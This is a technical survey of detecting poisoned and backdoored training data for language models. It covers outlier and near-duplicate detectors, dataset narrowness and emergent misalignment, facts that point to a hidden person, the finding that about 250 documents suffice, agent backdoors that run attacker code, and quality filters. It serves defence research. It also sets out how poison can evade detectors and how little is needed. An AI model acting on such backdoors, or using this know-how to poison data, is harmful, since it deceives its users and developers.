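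The type of poison explains part of this. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures caught most of the poison in simple code models when the trigger was also simple, such as a fixed piece of code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested poison with no trigger, at rates of 5% to 20%, on three code models. Activation clustering either missed many poisoned records or discarded much of the clean data, and raised many false alarms on datasets with no poison.

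Clustering works better when the planted behaviour is always the same. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) ignores the prompts and groups the responses by their words, giving more weight to rarer words. In a Chinese–English translation dataset, the poisoned responses clustered tightly while the clean ones stayed dispersed. The method needs no labels, but it depends on the attacker wanting similar responses every time. It also runs out of memory on large datasets unless an earlier filter has removed most of the clean records.

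### False alarms on rare text

The spectral signatures defense removes clean records by design. In CIFAR-10, a defender who expects 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes, because the defender doesn't know which class is poisoned. If 250 images are poisoned, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed are clean, which is about 7% of the clean data. The defender would lose at least as many clean images if none were poisoned.

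The clean records removed are the ones farthest from the average along the main direction of variation, or the ones in the smaller group, rather than a random sample. In a text dataset, these might be the only forty recipes in Welsh, a handful of court judgments among customer-service chats, or posts in a dialect that the embedding model rarely saw in training. A small group of legitimate records on an unusual subject can have exactly the same shape as a small group of poisoned ones. A defender can't distinguish them by distances alone, so someone has to read the flagged records.

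These false alarms are also harder to fix than those from a word list, because a distance in several hundred dimensions doesn't show what caused them.

### Poison placed with the detector in mind

So far the attackers have mostly not tried to avoid outlier detectors. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) studied one who does in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, first released as a preprint in 2018. Their attacker tried to make a classifier worse at its ordinary task rather than plant a backdoor.

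The study tested five detectors. Two measured a record's distance from its class average, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two classes. The other three used, respectively, the distance to the record's nearest neighbours, its training loss, and how poorly the data's main directions of variation described it. Each detector removed 5% of the records in every class, while the attacker could add only 3%, so a perfect detector could have removed every poisoned record.

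In tests, the five detectors stopped every earlier attack but failed against poison designed to evade all five. That poison raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

These results are for an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. When the test data was hidden, the three attacks did less damage but still raised the spam filter's error to between 10.9% and 19.0%. The loss detector regained much of its effectiveness when the attacker guessed the defender's training method wrongly, so keeping that method secret helps a little. The attacks were also less effective on two simple image datasets.

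The classifiers were linear models, which are far simpler than language models, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks carry over to neural networks. With language models too, poisoned records probably don't have to look unusual individually, and a detector's success against attackers who ignore it is probably weak evidence that it would catch attackers who try to evade it.

### Near-duplicates

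Outlier detectors flag records that are too far from the rest, so they can miss poison repeated across many similar records. Near-duplicate detection can catch this poison because it flags records that are too close to each other. Developers already use near-duplicate detection to remove repeated pages from web text.

A common method of comparing texts breaks each one into overlapping runs of a few words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number that occur in either. Two ten-word sentences that differ in one middle word have eight three-word runs each and share five, so they score 5/11, or 0.45. Two 100-word texts with the same difference score 0.94. A threshold of 0.8 would catch the long pair but miss the short one. Comparing embeddings instead of words can catch paraphrases, but it also matches texts that only share a subject.

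False alarms come from text that people repeat for good reasons, such as software licences, standard refusals, quotations from laws, and exercises that differ only in their numbers. Keeping one example from each flagged cluster reduces the loss of legitimate text, but it also keeps one example of the poison, which is harmless only if the attack depended on repetition.

Similarity to a likely victim is a weaker clue. Some of the poison in *You Autocomplete Me* targeted the users of one code repository and borrowed features of its code. A tool for finding copied code matched an average of 42 lines between the victim's files and the attacker's, compared with 46 between the victim's files and randomly chosen ones.

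### A test on mathematics data

In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested newer text detectors on a different kind of poison in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. Their attacker adds records to a crowdsourced dataset so that the trained model will reveal other contributors' questions. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.44%.

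One study mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset and ran three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and scores departures from it. DATE trains a model on tasks made from the text itself, such as spotting replaced words, and flags text on which the model does badly. SIK uses random partitions of text embeddings, an approach related to isolation forest. Each detector was run on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and flagged the most anomalous 2%. An LLM judge also rated each full record for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities.

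The table includes the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Detector | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Instruction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CVDD | Response | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instruction | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
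| DATE | Response | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DATE | Both | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SIK | Instruction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SIK | Response | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| SIK | Both | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LLM judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Five of the nine detector configurations caught no poisoned records. On responses, SIK had a precision and recall of about 0.02, the same as flagging 2% of the records at random. The judge's precision was also no better than chance, and its figures imply more than 200 false alarms for about four poisoned records.

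The poison was hard to find because it resembled the clean data. Each poisoned record asked for a mathematics question on some topic, and the response was a real question from the same dataset. Nothing in it was false, harmful or badly written, so the judge had little to flag, and the poisoned records covered the same subject as the clean ones. They were unusual only in that the response was a question instead of a solution. This may be why CVDD did best on responses, though it still missed most of the poison.

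DATE's recall of 0.400 is less impressive than it looks, because it probably means that DATE flagged two of five poisoned texts, along with about 100 clean ones. The 100 poisoned records shared only five different instructions, and Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors.

Removing the duplicates also hid the clearest sign of the attack, the 20 occurrences of each of the five instructions. Counting the copies before removing them might have exposed all 100 records, though an attacker could evade this check by varying the wording.

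## Datasets confined to one subject, and facts that point to one person

Word screens and outlier detectors both flag records that differ from clean ones. In 2025, a study gave defenders a reason to check the subject of the whole dataset too. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their study, the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

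Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training subject. The harmful content must also lie outside that subject, and the increase must reflect a real change in behaviour, not just a loss of ability. A model trained on insecure code meets this definition if it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, but not if it only puts flaws into a web form.

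The effect is usually partial. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured it in three models trained to show it. Each model answered 24 open-ended questions 50 times each, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 12.6% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, to 10% in one with 8 billion, and to 6% in a Llama model with 70 billion.

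It is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible in their tests, although the largest of the three models discussed above had the lowest rate. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it. A defender who looks only at the data therefore can't tell how much harm it will do, because that also depends on the model and the length of training.

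A narrow dataset does not by itself make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code requested for educational purposes. Both datasets were about as narrow as the harmful one, but neither made the models misaligned. Misalignment seems to require that enough of the records teach the same bad lesson. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 25% incorrect answers were enough for mild misalignment in a health dataset, and 75% in a code dataset, although a signal inside the model appeared at 5%. A defender can therefore use a measure of narrowness to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anything is wrong.

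### Measuring how narrow a dataset is

The simplest measures of domain concentration start with a list of topics. A classifier assigns each record to a topic, and the defender computes the entropy of the topic shares:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of records on topic k. The entropy H is 0 if every record is on one topic and ln K if K topics are equally common. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy.

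Suppose 90% of the records are on one topic and 1% are on each of ten others. Then

H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 10 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.0948 + 0.4605 = 0.5553

and exp(H) is about 1.7. The dataset has eleven topics, but it is only slightly more varied than a dataset with one.

Most of that entropy comes from the ten minor topics, which hold only a tenth of the records. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of ways to assess fine-tuning data, also describes Rényi entropy, which has a setting that controls how much rare topics count. When this setting is 2, the effective number of topics is 1/Σpₖ², or 1.2 in the example.

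A bigger problem is that the effective number of topics depends on the defender's list of topics. If the main topic is "programming" and the defender splits it into nine equally common subtopics, the effective number rises from 1.7 to 12.6, even though the data hasn't changed. The number is of little use unless the defender applies the same list to every dataset.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) describes a measure that needs no list. It puts the similarity of every pair of records in a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of records, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is the effective number of completely different records. Two records count as 2 if their similarity is 0, as about 1.75 if it is 0.5, and as 1 if they are identical.

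A cruder option is the average similarity between all pairs of records, which is high when a dataset covers one subject. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against it in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They compared 21 measures by whether they ranked datasets correctly when one of three things changed: the number of topics, how evenly the records were spread over them, and how different the topics were from each other. Entropy over a topic list ignores how different the topics are, so eleven branches of programming look as varied as eleven unrelated subjects.

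Average pairwise distance, the same measure reversed, did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which is computed on a network built from the embeddings, did best on those sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88, while the Vendi Score reached 0.77. Results also depended on the embedding model, and one built to capture writing style could not rank datasets by subject. None of the datasets contained poison, and because the tests only checked rankings, they give a defender no threshold for calling a dataset suspiciously narrow.

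The defender can also measure how far the topic shares pₖ are from those of a trusted reference mix, qₖ:

D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

This divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. It is infinite if the data contains a topic that the reference lacks, so in practice the defender has to give every topic in the reference a small minimum share. The choice of reference causes the same problem here as with word counts, because a hospital's data will look narrow next to a general web corpus even if none of it is poisoned.

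### A narrow set inside a broad one

An attacker who controls only part of the data can hide a narrow set of records in a broad dataset. Suppose the clean records are spread evenly over 50 topics, and the attacker adds records on one of those topics until the added records make up 2% of the total. The reference mix has the same 50 topics in equal shares. To calculate the average similarity, suppose that two records have a similarity of 0.6 if they are on the same topic and 0.1 if they are not.

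| Dataset | Effective topics | Average similarity | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one topic, 1% on each of ten others | 1.7 | 0.506 | 3.36 |
| Clean records spread over 50 topics | 50.0 | 0.110 | 0 |
| The same with a 2% narrow set | 49.6 | 0.110 | 0.008 |

All three measures easily pick out the first dataset, but none would raise suspicion about the last. If the attacker chose a new topic instead, the effective number of topics would rise to 51, so the poisoned dataset would look slightly broader than the clean one. Average similarity barely changes because pairs of planted records make up only 0.04% of all pairs.

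The defender therefore has to cluster the data first and then test each cluster. In the example, the narrow set is 2% of the dataset but about half of the records on its topic, and that topic is nearly twice as common as in the reference.

Clustering by subject makes every cluster narrow, so the test has to look for what the records in a cluster share besides their subject. An LLM judge could read 20 records from each of the 50 topics, 1,000 in all. A random sample of 1,000 would include more of the planted records, about 20 instead of 10, but they would be scattered among 980 others. Ten answers with the same kind of flaw are much easier to notice when they are read together.

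*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset where this would matter. It consists of recipes in the same form, but the fish recipes contain a poisonous ingredient and the rest are harmless. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% and 30% fish recipes. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to general questions, but both gave them to questions related to fish or the sea, more often when the share of harmful recipes was higher. A topic classifier might put the whole dataset under "recipes". A finer clustering would probably separate the fish recipes, and a reader of that cluster would find a poisonous ingredient in each one.

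Mixing in harmless data kept a general test of the model from detecting the problem but didn't remove it. The experiment didn't include proportions as low as 2%, so it is unclear how little of such data would still have an effect.

### Facts that fit one person

Clustering by subject fails when the planted records are about different subjects. Records of a person's birthplace, favourite food, religion and hobbies are connected by the person they describe, but they would end up in four clusters, and each would look normal in its own.

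Attribute clustering looks for this connection. The defender first has a language model extract the facts and traits that each record gives about its speaker or subject. The defender then groups facts that may belong together and asks whether one person, period or character fits all the facts in a group. A list of outdated bird names, for instance, fits a period rather than a person.

Surprisingly few facts are enough. If each fact fits one person in five and the facts are independent, the number of people who fit n facts is the population divided by 5ⁿ. With eight billion people and 14 facts, that is

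8,000,000,000 ÷ 5¹⁴ ≈ 1.3

so about 14 ordinary facts single out one person. One more brings the expected number down to about 0.3, which means that a complete match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Real facts are rarely independent. Someone born in Vienna probably speaks German, so the second fact adds little to the first, and a defender would need more than 14 such facts. The dead also count as candidates, and a pool of 100 billion people would take about 16 facts. But a small birthplace narrows the field by far more than a factor of five, and an attacker will usually want someone the model has learned a lot about. If there were a million such people, nine facts would be enough.

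Sturgeon and colleagues tested how many facts a model needs before it answers as the person the facts describe, with the facts in the prompt rather than in training data. They gave Llama 3.3 70B short first-person questions and answers that fitted a historical figure without naming the figure, then asked the model about its name, birthplace, era and occupation, and the most important person in its life. It never answered as the figure with two facts, but did so in 25% of its answers with ten facts and 50% with 32. These are averages, and the model adopted more famous figures 80% to 100% of the time and more obscure ones never. An LLM that searches a dataset for the hidden person may well miss obscure figures too, but a model trained on the data might not recognise them either.

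Requiring a match to one person may also be too strict a test. The researchers mixed 32 facts from the other figures in their study, so that no one person fitted them all. With this mixture, Llama's internal measure of truth still scored outdated beliefs 0.67 higher than other false claims, compared with 0.88 higher for facts about one figure and about 0.35 higher for neutral facts. A smaller model showed no such effect. Some mixtures may therefore suggest the past in general, and a detector that only looks for individuals would miss them.

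The hardest step is deciding which facts to group. If each fact has a one-in-five chance of fitting a given person, about 200 of 1,000 unrelated facts will fit that person. A detector that can group facts freely will therefore find a match for almost anyone, so it needs some other reason to group them, such as a shared format, contributor or batch. In a group of 30 unrelated facts, about six would fit any one person, so 28 matches would be striking. An attacker can remove the reasons for grouping the facts by varying the format and spreading the records over several accounts.

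### Two tests with the answer supplied

Draganov and colleagues tested their oracle word filter and oracle judge on the Hitler and Israeli-dishes datasets, which are of this general kind. The Hitler dataset consists of biographical facts that are each harmless but together fit Hitler.

| Dataset | Word filter, poison caught | Word filter, false-positive rate | LLM judge, poison caught | LLM judge, false-positive rate |
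|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit Hitler | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both defenders knew the attack in advance, which makes the judge's task much easier than attribute clustering. If the judge is told that the hidden person is Hitler, it can check each record separately against facts about him. A real defender has to work out that there is a hidden person at all, which can't be determined from any single record.

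The word filter's success on the biographical facts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Draganov and colleagues made the clean versions of these datasets, which the filter used as references, by removing the poison with rules based on features such as dates and tags in the answers. If the Hitler records carried a tag that the clean ones lacked, the tag would have had a very high frequency ratio, and the filter would have caught every Hitler record whatever the facts were. That may explain why the same filter missed all the dishes. Alternatively, the names of the dishes may have been too rare, or too common in the clean records, to stand out.

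### Legitimate datasets with the same shape

Most legitimate fine-tuning datasets are narrow, because developers fine-tune models to do a particular job. A phone company's support chats may be 90% about bills, and a law firm may train only on leases. Either dataset would have about 1.7 effective topics or fewer, like the worked example, and a detector that flagged datasets this narrow would flag much of the data used for legitimate fine-tuning.

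A reference dataset from the same field would help, because the defender could then compare leases with leases. But a defender who has a large, trusted set of leases may not need the suspect one.

Data that looks ordinary can be more worrying than data that is obviously narrow. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that an auditor would flag a list of bird names on sight, whereas ordinary-looking data on business skills made a deployed Claude model less honest.

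Attribute clustering has the same problem with biographies, notes for a museum guide, profiles of a company's founder and scripts for a game character, because each collects facts that fit one person. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical figures and types, including Darwin, and an attribute detector would probably flag all of these datasets.

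Identifying the person doesn't show whether the data is harmful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses sets of 16 innocuous biographical facts for 44 people and characters. Of these, 24 are harmful, such as Stalin and Voldemort, and 20 are benign, such as Marie Curie and Gandhi. The sets have the same form, so clustering alone would flag all 44. The defender then has to judge the person, which is easy with Stalin but much harder with a living politician whose supporters might want a model to take his side.

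It may help to flag only groups of records that point to someone they never name. An honest biography usually names its subject, while an attacker has a reason to leave the name out, since a keyword screen could find it. This rule would still flag riddles, anonymised case histories and first-person novels. It could also miss some attacks, because the facts in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* cover names, among other subjects.

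### A defender who does not know the attack

No one appears to have published a test of a concentration or attribute detector in which the defender did not know the attack. The closest is probably the test in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), where an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, audited fine-tuning jobs and rated the risk of each from 0 to 10. The LLM's instructions did not suggest any particular attack.

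The audits covered eight attacks and five harmless datasets, with 20 audits of each. The attacks included the insecure code, a version of it with a trigger, and a dataset with only 1% harmful records. None used facts about a hidden person. In each attack dataset, the individual records looked harmless enough to pass an ordinary content filter.

When the auditor could only look at records from the dataset, it caught 23.1% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at 5%. These rates count whole datasets, not records, so they are not comparable with those of the word filter and judge above. The false-positive rates also come from only 100 audits of the same five harmless datasets, so 1% is a single audit.

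The auditor struggled partly because it viewed one record at a time and stopped after a few. The researchers also gave it a summary of the entire dataset, which other copies of a model wrote piece by piece. When the auditor could also question the trained model, the summary raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 43.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and helped the auditor find the 1% of harmful records it had otherwise tended to miss. A pattern spread over many records is hard to see in a handful of them, so a similar summary might also help detect hidden people, though nobody seems to have tried it.

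Three of the five harmless datasets were narrow, and they show why a blind defender's task is difficult. One taught the model Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The auditor sometimes rated it as risky, with good reason, because the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Another was the educational insecure code, which doesn't cause emergent misalignment but could still help someone who wanted working exploits. The third covered the role of proteins in disease, and the auditor gave it high risk scores after mistaking it for false medical information.

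## A few hundred poisoned documents and the false-positive problem

How many false alarms a defender can tolerate depends on how rare the poison is. Until 2025, researchers usually described the amount of poison in pretraining data as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to have a measurable effect after later training. At a fixed percentage, the amount of poison grows with the dataset. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models therefore seemed safer, because an attacker would have to plant more text.

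### A number instead of a percentage

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this belief by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

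The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked at least as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

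One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. But this can't fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned documents also determined the outcome when model size stayed the same and only the amount of clean text changed.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned records were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 records or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how much a model changes with each example, mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 records, lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned records needed from 20 to 90.

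*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs that planted a hidden action in an agent. The number of poisoned records determined whether the backdoor took hold, while their share of the data had no consistent relationship with success. However, the attack that Draganov and colleagues designed does depend on the share.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic, a partner in the study, cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

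Souly and colleagues tried a small version of that training on the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. It brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in the pretrained model and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose them.

Hu and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, planted an agent backdoor that did survive a full course of later training on clean data. They chose a more dangerous behaviour, a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker controls. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 short documents.

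The headline success rate of 92.7% counts any success in 32 tries. The success rate per try was 50.9%.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Odd punctuation | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Odd punctuation | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
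| Odd punctuation | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages of three training runs, and the runs varied a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path, the 32-try rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

The two measures together also show that some prompts set off the backdoor much more reliably than others. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of setting it off per try, about 44% of prompts would do so at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The per-try rate is closer to the risk a user faces on a single request.

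A filter for suspicious formatting would have caught only the less effective version of this poison. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent, which such a filter could easily recognise. With the file path as trigger, these succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, measured over 32 tries, compared with 92.7% for the plain-prose documents.

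With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked after the later training at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts. Although 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, a behaviour that has to survive later training may need many more, so 250 is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall, because so little poison is enough. But their results at lower doses suggest that weaker filters could help quite a lot. In the largest model with the punctuation trigger, cutting the poison to a tenth, as a filter with 90% recall would, lowered the 32-try success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, though. Another run, with 50,000 documents in a smaller model and a smaller dataset, reached 20.8%. For the more effective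 file-path trigger, they didn't test doses between 250 documents and the full amount in the largest model, so it's unclear how good a filter would have to be against it.

### Why most flags are wrong

If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, the poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows, and a detector's flags become less trustworthy. Precision depends on the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the poisoned share of the data π:

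precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be better than most tested on text so far. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones, so only about one flag in 10,500 would be correct.

| Dataset | False-positive rate | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Precision |
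|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 million documents, 250 poisoned | 1% | 248 | 2,600,000 | 0.0095% |
| 260 million documents, 250 poisoned | one in a million | 248 | 260 | 49% |
| 10,000 records, 100 poisoned | 5% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 10,000 records, 100 poisoned | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

All four rows assume 99% recall. Raising recall to 100% would add two or three correct flags in the pretraining corpus and barely change the precision. Only a much lower false-positive rate helps, and it must fall to about one in a million before a flagged document is as likely to be poisoned as clean. In the fine-tuning dataset, where 1% of the records are poisoned, a false-positive rate of 1% is enough for the same odds.

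The agent backdoor lies between the two. If 0.1% of documents are poisoned, the same detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 9%, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. Detecting half a million poisoned documents is still more manageable than detecting 250.

The same problem affects systems that look up documents when answering a question. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a detector for poisoned documents in these systems. It acknowledges that when attacks are rare, false alerts will outnumber real detections unless the false-positive rate is extremely low.

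Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to verify. A detector that raises no false alarms on 5,000 clean records could still have a true rate as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 156,000 false flags in the pretraining corpus. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a researcher would need to test about three million clean documents without a false alarm.

### Dropping the flagged text

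However, a developer can drop all the flagged documents without knowing which flags are correct. At a 1% false-positive rate, that leaves more than 257 million of the 260 million documents. Pretraining pipelines already discard most of what they collect, so losing another 1% would probably make little difference.

*CleanBase* (2026) similarly argues that removing clean documents from a collection that a model searches may hardly matter when other documents contain the same knowledge.

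This makes low precision much less of an objection, and recall becomes a cost to the attacker. If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who wants n of them to remain has to plant

n / (1 − r)

To leave 250 poisoned documents in the training data after filtering, an attacker needs to plant 2,500 if the filter has 90% recall, 25,000 at 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. A filter with much lower recall would stop an attacker who doesn't know about it and plants only 250. Removing 60% of them would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

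This calculation assumes that recall stays at 99% for the actual attack. Most high recall figures for text detectors come from attacks that the defender knew about or that left an obvious trace. The best detector achieved 39% recall on the poisoned mathematics questions, and at that rate the attacker would need only about 410 documents. Recall is also an average, so a filter with 99% recall might catch all the poison from 99 attackers and none from the hundredth, who would then need only 250 documents.

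It also assumes, not quite correctly, that planting more documents is harder and that the filter treats each one separately. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make that page longer, and argues that gaining access to the data was already a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. But 25,000 similar documents may be easier to find than 250 because they form a larger cluster.

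Dropping flagged text takes little effort unless someone has to read it first. A developer might have to read it to find out who planted the poison, or before accusing a supplier. At one minute per document, reading 2.6 million flagged documents to find 248 poisoned ones would take about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Reading the 594 flags in the fine-tuning example at a 5% false-positive rate would take about ten hours.

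The loss also matters when false alarms are concentrated in particular kinds of writing. If the corpus contains 1.3 million documents in a minority language, a filter could delete all of them while flagging only 0.5% of the corpus. Knowledge that appears in only a few documents could also be lost entirely. The loss could exceed 1%, since *TraceGuard* (2026) removed between 5% and 20% of several image-and-text collections that contained no poison.

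Losing clean data often does more harm in fine-tuning. The 10,000-record example has only 495 false alarms, but experts may have written those records by hand, and there may be no others like them.

### What ordinary curation removes

Developers already filter their data for quality, which makes poisoning somewhat harder. Souly and colleagues didn't measure how much harder, because they put their poison directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues did, with a method they call HALFLIFE. They estimate that about 0.13% of poisoned comments get through, so an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

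Three sets of filters removed most of the pages with planted comments. Of these pages, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English filters, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality classifier. Removing duplicates made no difference. Adding a poison detector with 99% recall would raise the number of pages an attacker needs from 190,000 to about 19 million.

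In a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need to post on roughly 850,000 of them, even without a poison detector. That is a lot of comments, but spammers automate this kind of posting. The estimates come from one open pipeline and simulated comments, so they could be quite different for a commercial developer.

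Graf and colleagues also let a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed the filters. The revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering. This may be because the filters evaluate the whole page, and a comment is only a small part of it. If so, a detector that scored comments separately might do better against the original poison but would also give an attacker more to optimise against.

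Whether an attacker's text reaches the training data also depends on the route it takes. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in stored web pages, but none contained a text advertisement. The advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. Even after loading 10,000 pages in a browser, the researchers found no advertiser-written text in the extracted pages.

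Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that random characters survived paraphrasing in only 1.2% of documents. If the gibberish backdoor survived at the same rate, an attacker would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

Fluent but wrong text also passes filters for code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the output of Poison Fountain, the project that feeds bad text to AI crawlers. They found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for preparing code, close to the 95.0% for real code.

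They also studied crawler tarpits, sites that trap AI crawlers in endless generated pages. At first only 16.4% of this text passed curation, but a trivial change in punctuation raised the figure to 91.9%. Common Crawl already contained 564 different documents from three sites running tarpit tools, and one tarpit page was in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. The researchers didn't show that this text had changed any model's behaviour.

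Quality filters can be much stricter in fine-tuning, where developers often keep only the best-rated records. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether such filtering removes poison that weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. They mixed 100 poisoned records with 1,900 clean ones, scored them all with a model that rates text quality, and removed the lowest-scoring records.

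| Share of data removed | Openly harmful poison kept | Harmless-looking poison kept | Harmful poison rewritten to score well, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 58–98% | 100% |
| 30% | 6% | 58–88% | 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 58–88% | 100% |
| 70% | 6% | 58–88% | 91–100% |
| 90% | 0% | 12–39% | 91–92% |

The ranges cover three models and, for the harmless-looking poison, two ways of choosing it. The quality filter quickly removed openly harmful records, even when it deleted only a tenth of the data. But at the strictest setting, it kept more than three times as much harmless-looking poison in five of the six cases as random deletion would have, which is about 10%.

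Even so, the harmless-looking poison that remained after the strictest filtering did little damage. Models trained on data containing it scored 1.67 to 2.05 on a five-point harmfulness scale, compared with 1.65 to 1.73 for models trained without poison.

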